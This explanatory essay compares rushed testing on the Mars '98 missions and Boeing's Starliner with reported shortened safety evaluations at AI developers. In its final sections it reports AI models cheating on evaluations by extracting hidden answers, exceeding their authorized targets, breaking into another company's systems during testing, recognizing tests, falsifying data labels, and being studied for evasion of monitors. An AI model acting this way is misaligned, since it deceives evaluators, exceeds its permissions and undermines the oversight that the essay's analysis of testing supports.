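Some of the lander's tests could not have found the errors they were meant to find. After landing, the lander was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if it heard nothing from Earth for a set time. By mistake, the software began this countdown only after the lander had received a command on the surface. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, no command could have arrived and the countdown would never have started. Engineers ran several tests of this stage, but in each one they sent the lander commands after the simulated landing. This started the countdown and hid the error, so repeating the tests would not have revealed it. The error probably didn't cause the loss, partly because a separate set of instructions would usually have switched receivers a few days later.

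The project also lost some of the value of its design reviews. Reviewers raised most of the right technical concerns, and a staff member made sure the project answered each one in writing before launch. But project managers usually approved the answers based on assurances from Lockheed Martin, the contractor whose work the reviewers had questioned. In many areas, no independent expert checked whether the answers solved the problems, and some answers did not. JPL's board thought this was probably an unintended result of the project's limited funding. It recommended sending each answer back to the person who had raised the concern, who could then take any objection to senior managers but not veto the decision.

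The critical design review, the last major check before construction, took place before the heating design for the propulsion system was far enough along to judge. The project should have held a follow-up review but didn't. The board thought such a review could have found the problems that later appeared in flight.

More time would clearly have helped with the late radio and batteries on Deep Space 2, but its effect on the mistakes is harder to judge. Many people on Mars '98 were overworked, which made them more likely to forget a retest or miss the significance of an odd result. However, the lander's engineers had seven months to repeat the test of unfolding its legs, and the backup receiver test would have missed the error however much time they had. Someone needed to question the tests themselves to catch these mistakes.

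### The missions that succeeded

According to NASA's assessment team, the Mars Global Surveyor and Mars Pathfinder teams had more margin than Mars '98 and rigorously followed sound engineering practice, including test-as-you-fly. They also kept continuity between the people who built the spacecraft and those who flew it. On Mars '98, the project manager's responsibility ended at launch, and a separate group that was also responsible for several other spacecraft took over. Pathfinder spent about $21 million (in 1999 dollars) on project management, mission engineering and preparing for operations, while Mars '98 spent about $11 million on the same work for two spacecraft. This probably mattered more to the orbiter than to the lander, because the orbiter's navigators badly needed to understand the spacecraft they had inherited.

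Careful testing did not prevent every fault on the successful missions. A solar panel problem delayed Mars Global Surveyor's move into its final orbit. The assessment team also knew how each mission had ended when it judged the testing. JPL's board examined the lander function by function because it had failed, whereas the assessment team described Pathfinder's testing only in general terms. Pathfinder's testing may also have had gaps that happened not to cause a failure.

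Deep Space 1 is the most useful comparison for Deep Space 2, since both were meant to prove new technology. Deep Space 1 had many problems early in its development, and the assessment team rated its engineering discipline as mixed. But with a later launch and reduced requirements, it demonstrated 12 new technologies. Deep Space 2's managers couldn't postpone its launch to wait for the radio and batteries, because it was attached to the Polar Lander, which had to leave during a fixed window. The comparison isn't exact, since Deep Space 1 also got extra help and didn't have to survive an impact at 200 meters per second.

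## Starliner's divided software test and its later flights

Unlike the Mars missions, Boeing's Starliner capsule had no fixed launch window, and NASA and Boeing postponed its flights repeatedly. It still flew in 2019 with two serious software errors. In 2024 it carried two astronauts, although nobody had shown that its thrusters could withstand the heat of the flight.

In 2014, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. The companies own their capsules and sell NASA the flights. Under a fixed price, the company pays for most of the extra work, including extra tests. Boeing's additional costs passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The original contract called for a finished capsule by 2017, as Vanderbilt Law School notes, so Boeing was about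 two years late when Starliner first flew.

### A clock wrong by 11 hours

On December 20, 2019, an Atlas V rocket launched an uncrewed Starliner toward the International Space Station. The capsule was supposed to fire its engines about half an hour after liftoff to reach a stable orbit. It didn't, because its software timed the burn by a mission clock that was about 11 hours ahead, so the scheduled time had already passed.

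Starliner took the time from the rocket's computer. The rocket sets the correct launch time only during the final countdown, but because of a coding error the capsule read it hours before then. Controllers in Houston tried to order the burn by radio but had trouble connecting. Starliner eventually reached a stable orbit, but it had used too much fuel to go on to the station. It landed in New Mexico two days later.

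Boeing had tested the software one part of the mission at a time and had never run it continuously from launch to docking. Its joint simulations with United Launch Alliance (ULA), the maker of the rocket, ended when the capsule separated. The capsule's clock would already have been wrong by then, but the first engine firing that depended on it came later. A separate test of the later flight might also have missed the error, because testers have to enter a starting time. If they enter the correct one, they can't discover that the capsule would have read a different one.

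John Mulholland, who managed the program for Boeing, said that running the joint simulation "for a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the problem. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports his explanation of both errors.

After the clock failure, engineers searched the rest of the software for similar mistakes and found the second error while Starliner was still in orbit. It affected the separation of the capsule's two parts. Shortly before reentry, the crew module, which has the heat shield, drops the service module, which has most of the thrusters. The service module then fires thrusters to move away. The software uses data called a "jet map" to identify the service module's thrusters and valves, and it needs a different map after separation. Boeing had loaded only the map for the attached spacecraft, so the service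 module could have hit the crew module and damaged the heat shield.

The controller that used the map came from another program's design. When Boeing ran this software's qualification test, the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster test firings, so engineers used an emulator, a simulated version of it. The emulator had the wrong map too, and the software passed the test. By December the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers might not have looked for the error without the clock failure, but during the flight they reran the separation on the controller, found the error and sent Starliner a correction before it left orbit.

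### Boeing's reasons for dividing the test

A single computer run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Mulholland said his engineers thought it made more sense to divide the mission and test each piece thoroughly. He denied that they had consciously taken a shortcut, and called the decision "definitely not a matter of cost", according to Space Daily's *Boeing says longer Starliner software tests could have prevented flight failure*. He also said the team hadn't recognized how much depended on the clock.

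Half an hour of simulated flight would have been enough to find the clock error, so the length of a full run is a poor explanation for missing it. The joint simulation stopped where ULA's part of the mission ended and Boeing's began, which may have seemed a natural place to stop. But the error was in information that passed from the rocket to the capsule and had no visible effect until after they separated.

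A continuous run of the whole mission could still have missed the wrong jet map if engineers had used the same faulty emulator. They needed the real controller, which meant waiting for it to return from New Mexico or getting a second one. It isn't clear why they went ahead without it.

Mulholland was defending his own team, so his statement doesn't settle whether the schedule played a part. Boeing was certainly under schedule pressure. UPI (2020) reported that NASA wanted to end its dependence on Russian capsules and that both Boeing and SpaceX were years late. In 2026, NASA's Inspector General also linked Boeing's unrealistic schedules to problems that included shortcomings in its software. However, there is no published finding that Boeing divided this test to save time. The evidence fits a deliberate cut in testing no better than it fits a misjudgment about which parts of the mission could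 safely be tested separately.

### The review and the new testing rule

NASA and Boeing set up a joint review team, which they called independent although both had a stake in the result. In March 2020 the team reported 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing and recommended 61 corrective actions. GeekWire noted that NASA didn't immediately release the full lists. Boeing accepted all 61 actions, which included better code reviews, more training, and emulators similar enough to the real equipment to reveal faults.

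NASA also designated the flight a "high visibility close call", a category for events that did little harm but could have become serious mishaps. NASA had used the designation about 24 times since 2004. One earlier case was a 2013 leak in astronaut Luca Parmitano's spacesuit, which could have suffocated him.

The team finished in July 2020 with 80 recommendations. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* describes the most prominent, which was to run an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much of the actual flight hardware as possible. The continuous run addressed the clock error, and the use of flight hardware addressed the jet map error. Boeing had set aside $410 million in case it had to repeat the flight, which it did. Skipping the 25-hour simulation was a bad decision, even allowing for the work of preparing it.

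Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew program, concluded that the agency was also at fault because it hadn't overseen Boeing closely enough, which had let software problems go unnoticed. NASA planned to place some of its staff with Boeing's software team, audit more of the flight software and reexamine the evidence that software would control known hazards. It also promised to improve its independent verification and validation, in which people separate from the developer check its work.

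Boeing applied the new rule before the next flight. In April 2021, flight controllers ran a simulated mission from 26 hours before launch through docking, 32 hours of preparation for undocking, and landing, according to SciTechDaily. ExecutiveGov reported that Boeing also checked the accuracy of its simulators and emulators. Ex Terra's *Software Milestone Achieved by Starliner Team* describes a later rehearsal in which a crew used the flight software to work through a mission from before launch to landing.

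The changes seem to have helped. Starliner reached the station on both of its later flights, and the main failures on those flights were in hardware. But Boeing had also reviewed every line of the software after 2019, so the improvement can't be attributed to the end-to-end test alone, and two flights are a small sample. Because the test ran the software in a laboratory, it also couldn't show whether a thruster would overheat in space.

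### The thrusters before 2024

Engineers qualify a part by showing that it works across the range of conditions expected in flight, and they have no direct evidence that it will work outside that range. Starliner's service module has groups of small steering thrusters inside structures called doghouses, where heat can build up. NASA's investigators later found that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that temperatures there "could exceed qualification limits". The Space Review's *We failed them* gives this and many of their other findings.

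Starliner had propulsion problems on every flight. In 2019 ten thrusters failed after the clock error caused them to fire far too often. In August 2021, during preparations for the second uncrewed launch, 13 of the 24 valves controlling the oxidizer, the chemical that burns the fuel, stuck closed. Boeing and NASA called off the launch and replaced the service module, which took many months. Starliner flew again in May 2022, docked with the station and landed safely, but three more thrusters failed during the flight.

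Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, criticized how the agency and Boeing had investigated these failures. He said investigators had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained, and had sometimes identified the wrong cause, according to the news site NASASpaceflight (2026). They also had little data, because Starliner sent measurements to the ground at a low rate and couldn't store enough of them on board to diagnose the faults, as Briefly's *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner* explains.

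Before the crewed flight, NASA said of Starliner's 2022 flight that "All Orbital Flight Test-2 anomalies are closed". Closing an anomaly is an administrative decision that managers can make without knowing why the part failed. A list with every anomaly closed may therefore look like better evidence than it is.

NASA accepted the risk of further thruster problems and approved the crewed flight. The investigators wrote that it did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and that this misrepresented how serious the danger was. Unlike the managers who approved Deep Space 2, who knew which test was missing, Starliner's managers had underestimated the risk they were weighing, so even a careful decision could have gone wrong.

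### The crewed flight of June 2024

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on June 5, 2024, for a test flight of eight to 14 days. As Starliner approached the station the next day, its computer shut down five thrusters that weren't performing properly. The capsule could no longer move forward, and it had less control over tilting up or down and turning left or right. Controllers and the crew got four of the five thrusters working again, and Starliner docked. The investigators supported the decision to continue, because backing away or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse.

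The thruster shutdowns were probably related to heat and heavy use. In some valves, a small Teflon seal called a poppet had deformed and restricted the flow of oxidizer. Some of the oxidizer had probably also vaporized before reaching the thrusters, and the guidance software had fired them heavily. The investigators found that manual flying hadn't specifically contributed to the shutdowns, although R&D World reported that early analysis had attributed them particularly to periods of manual flying in direct sunlight.

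The failure was difficult to reproduce on the ground. SpaceNews reported that in July 2024, engineers at NASA's White Sands Test Facility used heaters to imitate the effects of sunlight and repeated firing, but couldn't reach the temperatures that the flight data indicated, even though they already knew what they were looking for. A similar test before the flight might easily have missed the problem and given false confidence. In 2025 NASA planned to fire several thrusters together inside a single doghouse, partly to check its models of the heat, which is much closer to testing as you fly. Aerospace America reported that the root cause was still unknown in February 2026.

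The flight also had faults that had little to do with overheating. Seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds, which carry the gas that pressurizes the propulsion system, leaked, most probably because the oxidizer had degraded their seals. The capsule was also required to be able to make the engine firing that brings it out of orbit even after two failures, and it couldn't. This flaw had been in the design since early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch, as SpaceQ (2026) reports from the investigation. Finding it would have required only a careful comparison of the design with its requirements, without a heated chamber or long simulation.

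NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024. During the descent, a thruster in the crew module failed, probably because of corrosion, leaving only one to control one direction of movement. Investigators said that if that one had also failed with astronauts on board, they would have died. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

### Always within months of a launch

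In February 2025 NASA appointed a Program Investigation Team to examine the crewed flight. The team finished its report in November. In February 2026 NASA published the report and classified the flight as a mishap of the most serious type. The published version is about 312 pages long, with many redactions in the technical sections. For the organizational part, the investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers.

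They identified three root causes, none of them technical:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach when it set up the contract, so it knew too little about the spacecraft it was accepting.
- Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making all the parts function together, was inadequate, and it supervised its subcontractors too loosely. As a result, the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which they had been qualified.
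- The commercial crew program was so committed to having two successful companies that it accepted more risk.

The program's rules, as well as a shortage of inspectors, limited NASA's oversight. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes the investigators as writing that these rules had prohibited NASA teams from giving feedback during key design phases, or from requiring Boeing to resolve the feedback they did submit. Light oversight can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX worked in the same program, had technical problems and delays of its own, and still obtained certification to carry astronauts in 2020. Light oversight probably matters most when the contractor's own engineering is weak, because then nobody else is in a position to notice the problems.

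The third cause is hard to separate from schedule pressure. Witnesses often said they believed that the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". NASA acknowledged that the goal of having two companies had influenced engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission", so the evidence that this goal weakened testing before launch is less direct.

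The investigators also found that Starliner was within six months of a scheduled launch for 41 of the 60 months before its crewed flight. It went through more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. The investigators concluded that being constantly close to launch had caused stress and fatigue, damaged trust and limited work to reduce risk.

Starliner's crewed flight took place about seven years after the original deadline. That was more than enough time in total to study the thrusters, but it came as a series of shorter delays. Suppose engineers propose a nine-month series of tests when the launch is five months away. Managers decide this would take too long and choose a smaller series. If other problems then delay the launch by four months, there would have been time for the full series, but nobody has started it. When this happens several times, a program can be years late and still never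 have time for a long test.

The real program wasn't quite so rigid, since NASA and Boeing did stop for the stuck valves in 2021 and replaced a whole service module. They seem to have been more willing to delay for a fault that obviously prevented a launch than for one that might appear in flight. The interviews are also limited evidence, because people asked about a failure afterward may remember their doubts as stronger than they were. The 41-month figure doesn't depend on memory, but it measures only how near the launches were, not which tests the program gave up.

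A second inquiry, by NASA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, reached a similar conclusion about the schedule in June 2026. According to its report, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, NASA was overconfident because Boeing had long experience and was using components that had flown before. The agency therefore accepted unrealistic schedules for launches and flight tests, which led to shortcomings in Starliner's hardware, software, propulsion and simulator testing. NASA also had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's data from flight simulator training but didn't use it, so it never fully analyzed the failures that occurred during that training.

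Boeing proposed the schedules, but NASA had its own reasons for wanting to move quickly. In 2019, the Inspector General's office questioned $187 million in payments to Boeing, which NASA OIG says the agency had intended to reduce delays. Howell (2026) reports in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that the 2026 auditors described "pressure to adhere to this aggressive schedule". NASA accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, which include drawing up a schedule for the next flights with Boeing, getting access to companies' simulator tests and delaying some payments until Starliner is certified.

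### Boeing's response and the next flights

Boeing didn't dispute the February report. It thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes" since the flight. NASASpaceflight noted that the statement didn't address Isaacman's criticism of leadership. Isaacman had directed much of that criticism at NASA, which had accepted the capsule and launched the crew.

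He promised that no astronauts would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. He also refused to commit to the existing target of an uncrewed flight as early as April 2026, because he didn't want to continue the pattern of "endless target launch dates". April passed without a launch. In June a member of NASA's safety advisory panel said that the teams had closed 22 of the 28 in-flight anomalies from 2024 but overheating in the doghouses was still holding up the next flight, according to Spaceflight Now. By then NASA and Boeing had formed a team to make sure there was a complete plan for qualifying the propulsion system.

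On September 28, 2026, NASA announced that the uncrewed flight, Starliner-1, would take cargo to the station in December or January. A month later, Emily B (2026) reported in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that the spacecraft was fully assembled and the target was January 2027. NASA plans to fly astronauts again in mid-2028. The changes to Starliner include a faster data recorder to measure the thrusters' performance more precisely, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). The recorder should help with the lack of data that hampered earlier investigations.

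Starliner-1 won't test every change in flight. Boeing has already modified the service module to reduce heating, and NASA will use the flight to check the result. But engineers from NASA and the companies will finish redesigning the thruster valves only after the flight, and Boeing will then also install new crew module thrusters and batteries, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). Unless NASA adds another uncrewed flight, the first spacecraft to fly with all of these parts will carry astronauts. The plan leaves almost a year and a half to test the parts on the ground, and the temperatures recorded on Starliner-1 should make those tests more realistic than those in 2024.

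## What is reported about shortened safety testing at AI developers

Most of the evidence on shortened testing at AI developers concerns OpenAI, but outsiders have also written more about OpenAI's testing, so this doesn't show that it rushes more than its competitors. For example, the organization METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluation reports as partnerships with a developer. Nine of them cover an OpenAI model, five cover an Anthropic model (two cover both), and none covers a model from Google or xAI.

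The reported times also measure different things. One figure may cover a whole testing program, another only the company's final round of tests, and a third only the days one outside group had with the model. A company could test a model for months and still give an outside group only a week.

### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it announced its preparedness program the same year. GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply the program's rules. Three people, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, later told The Washington Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. They said that company leaders had set the May date and that testers had fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. One of them said that "we basically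 failed at the process" and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took a week. He said this was enough time to complete them but called the timing "squeezed" and not the best way to work. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

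The one-week figure comes from anonymous sources, but it is fairly reliable because critics and defenders both accept it. They disagree about whether a week was enough. The critics didn't claim that GPT-4o was dangerous. Employees expected it to pass, and many were dismayed mainly because OpenAI seemed to treat its new procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI had prepared for the short schedule. In April the representative discussed it with company leaders, and they agreed that if any test results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests so that it could begin as soon as it had the model. It also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results.

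The managers of Mars '98 had no earlier, tested lander to fall back on. OpenAI's plan would have let it keep its release date without releasing a model that had failed its tests. But the plan depended on testers finding any problem within the week and reviewers recognizing it in the short time they had.

Two former employees criticized OpenAI under their own names, though neither said how long GPT-4o was tested. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a shipping date. He left in February 2024, so he was describing earlier work.

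Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

### "Just days" for o3

In April 2025, less than a year after that promise, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time sharply. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that the company used to allow months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, from 2023, had six months of testing, while testers had only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

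City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that a person who was testing for OpenAI at the time called the change "reckless". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke under his own name, complained more generally that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that all of the companies were in a rush.

All four articles summarize the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is still substantial, because the report had eight sources, which is a lot for a story like this, and some of them took part in the testing. But the comparison with GPT-4 may make the change look more sudden than it was. OpenAI had already compressed its final tests of GPT-4o into a week in 2024, so much of the reduction may have happened before o3.

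The Financial Times made two other claims that are easier to check than the number of days. One was that OpenAI had cut back on fine-tuning, a form of elicitation in which testers train a model further on specialized data. OpenAI had committed to such tests for risks like biological weapons, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. This partly supports the claim, although OpenAI could have run tests that it didn't report.

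The other claim was that OpenAI had run some tests on checkpoints that it later developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI cited the efficiency of automated tests. It also said that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. A spokesperson later suggested it was unfair to describe the testing as reduced. OpenAI did not give a different number of days in any of these replies. If the eight sources were right, OpenAI does not seem to have kept its promise to allow more time.

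### What outside testers have published

Outside testers have reported some of the times they were given. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025, and OpenAI's system card gives the same timing and version. METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, the predecessor of o3.

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. It used five tasks in an evaluation it called preliminary, which aimed to find out whether the model was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's AI research. METR didn't try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend, or check Anthropic's compliance with any threshold in its policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR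 approved the final text. Ten business days may well be enough for five tasks, so this figure doesn't show that anyone shortened the testing.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, including its tests of the updated variants.

METR (2026) describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in detail but doesn't say how long it lasted. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one with safeguards removed. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval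 of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. It attributed this to the cheating and not to a lack of time, so GPT-5.6 Sol isn't an example of shortened testing either.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it.

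The main evidence of a decline in 2026 is what the anonymous testers told Axios in July. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios under his own name that short testing windows and limited access result from companies' freedom to decide whether outsiders can test their models at all. He didn't name a model or say how many days testers had.

| Model | Reported time | What the time covers | Evidence | Developer's response |
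|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | OpenAI's evaluations before launch | Three anonymous people and an anonymous company representative, in the Sun Journal | Said the week was sufficient and it had not cut corners |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | One week | METR's access before release, to an earlier checkpoint | Statements by METR and OpenAI | Gave the figure in its system card |
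| o3 (April 2025) | "Just days", compared with six months for GPT-4 | Evaluations by staff and outside groups | Eight anonymous people, in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* | Said it had balanced speed and thoroughness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated | METR's access, including the final checkpoint | Report by METR | Reviewed and approved the text |
| Unnamed models (July 2026) | Days instead of weeks | Outside testers' access | Anonymous testers, in Axios | No developer named |
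| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Ten business days | METR's access | Report by METR | Included METR's summary in its system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 18 days | SecureBio's work from first access to final report | Report by SecureBio | Supplied updated variants for retesting |

The written statements say outside testers had between one week and two and a half weeks. No two statements cover the same tester and company, so they can't show whether outside testers were getting less time by 2026. METR does seem to have tested more finished versions over time, since it had earlier checkpoints of o1 and GPT-4.5 but the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

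### System cards and the pace of releases

If a developer publishes its system card late or not at all, outsiders can't tell which tests it ran before the release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. METR lists its report on GPT-4o under August 7, 2024, about three months after the launch. Neither case shows that OpenAI released a model before finishing its tests, since testers can finish long before anyone publishes the results.

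In 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched the model, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company made Astra available to a limited set of organizations first and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A gradual release gives a company a little time to notice problems before most people have the model.

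New models and updates now follow each other quickly. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to two other models, on October 7. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on October 26, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The average gap was 25 days, and at that pace seven more releases would come out before a six-month evaluation like the one reported for GPT-4 was finished.

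Companies can test several models at once, so a gap of 25 days doesn't mean 25 days of testing. SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on the day OpenAI published the addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. But the same safety staff and outside groups may have to work on one release after another, with little time in between to improve their tests.

Less evidence is available about Google's Gemini models and xAI's Grok models. The press reports on GPT-4o and o3 concern OpenAI, and Axios doesn't say whose models its anonymous testers were describing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that xAI do more risk assessment and publish its evaluations in future model cards, the equivalent of system cards. It recommended that Google DeepMind invest more in outside tests for dangerous capabilities, be more open about them, and publish results for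 models without safety guardrails. These recommendations suggest that the institute thought both companies were disclosing too little, but they don't show that either had rushed its tests. They are also more than a year old. METR lists no report on a Grok model, but it says that xAI has given it access to models.

### The developers' case

Developers have three main arguments that a short final round of testing can be enough, and all three have some support.

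Their first argument is that automated tests are fast. The automated audit described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) covers thousands of simulated scenarios. A company with enough computing power can run many of these at once, so a week of testing in 2026 may cover far more than a week did in 2023. Anthropic also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

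Some tests still need people. OpenAI had to book human evaluators for GPT-4o, and Anthropic used biologists and chemists to judge Mythos 5.1. Automation also speeds up the development of new models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. If development speeds up as much as testing does, faster testing doesn't ease the time pressure on testers.

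Developers also point out that they test checkpoints throughout training, so the days between the final version and the release are only part of the testing time. More than 70 outside experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, and OpenAI used their findings to build evaluations around weaknesses in earlier checkpoints. The single week of final testing for GPT-4o looks less alarming because the testers already knew a good deal about the model.

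Earlier tests become less useful the more the model changes afterward. The changes can be large, as they were when OpenAI corrected the weakness that SecureBio had found in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. That change was deliberate, but a company could also weaken a model's refusals by accident late in training.

The third argument is that successive models are often similar, so developers don't have to test each one from scratch. METR used this reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, when it mainly checked whether the model was a small step beyond GPT-5. The new model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which fitted the existing trend. METR then made a deliberately pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models over the next six months and got a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. It judged that even models at that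 level would probably be unable to automate most AI research or to survive on their own outside human control. An evaluation like this can cover several releases, as long as progress stays on trend.

However, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI without independently verifying them, including one that the company had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model. The projection also covered only six months. By June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so METR could no longer tell from its tests whether progress was still on trend.

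Models with similar abilities can also behave differently. Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological evaluations, and it released Opus 5.5 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Anthropic would have missed this if it had assumed Opus 5.5 would behave like its predecessors.

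The argument is weakest when a new model is a big advance over the last one. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Results from the older model would have been poor predictors of Astra's behavior and abilities.

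Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He was writing about the pace of AI development in general, so his statement doesn't confirm that OpenAI had cut back its testing of any particular model.

### Testing before the final weeks

None of these reports shows that shortened testing led to a particular harm. According to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, but this happened during safety testing, before any release.

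Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, thinks that testing just before a release is now too late, because a capable model with bad aims could already do damage while the company is training it or testing it internally. Testing during training would also give outsiders more time without moving the release date. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

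Governments can also affect how much time testers get. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the US administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute before release. The administration reversed this decision by October. A developer that followed such a request would give the institute no time to test a model before release, however long the developer's own schedule was.

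On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, for a first phase of work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of this promise. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the scope of a four-month pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. The pilot is far longer than the one to three weeks that METR and SecureBio had with individual models, but the extra time can't make up for evidence that the testers aren't allowed to see.

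## What a shorter AI safety evaluation can miss

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. It looked for strategic deception and sabotage in six simulated environments and found little of either. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo didn't consider this result substantial evidence that the model was aligned, because the testing window was short and because Astra's written reasoning often showed that it had recognized a test. A longer testing window would not have kept Astra from recognizing tests.

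The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor it. AISI couldn't complete the tests in which the model works through a task on its own, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

### Tests that more computers can speed up

A test with a fixed set of questions is easy to speed up because the answers don't depend on one another. Automated attacks, in which one model writes jailbreaks and tries them on another, can be sped up in much the same way. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That would take about 23 years on one chip but, in principle, 20 hours on 10,000 chips.

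Running a test many times is the best way to find rare behavior. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the task only 100 times would have about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. Apollo had high-speed access for two of its three days, so it may have learned more about this behavior than a group with slow access would have in a month.

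### Work that needs people or time

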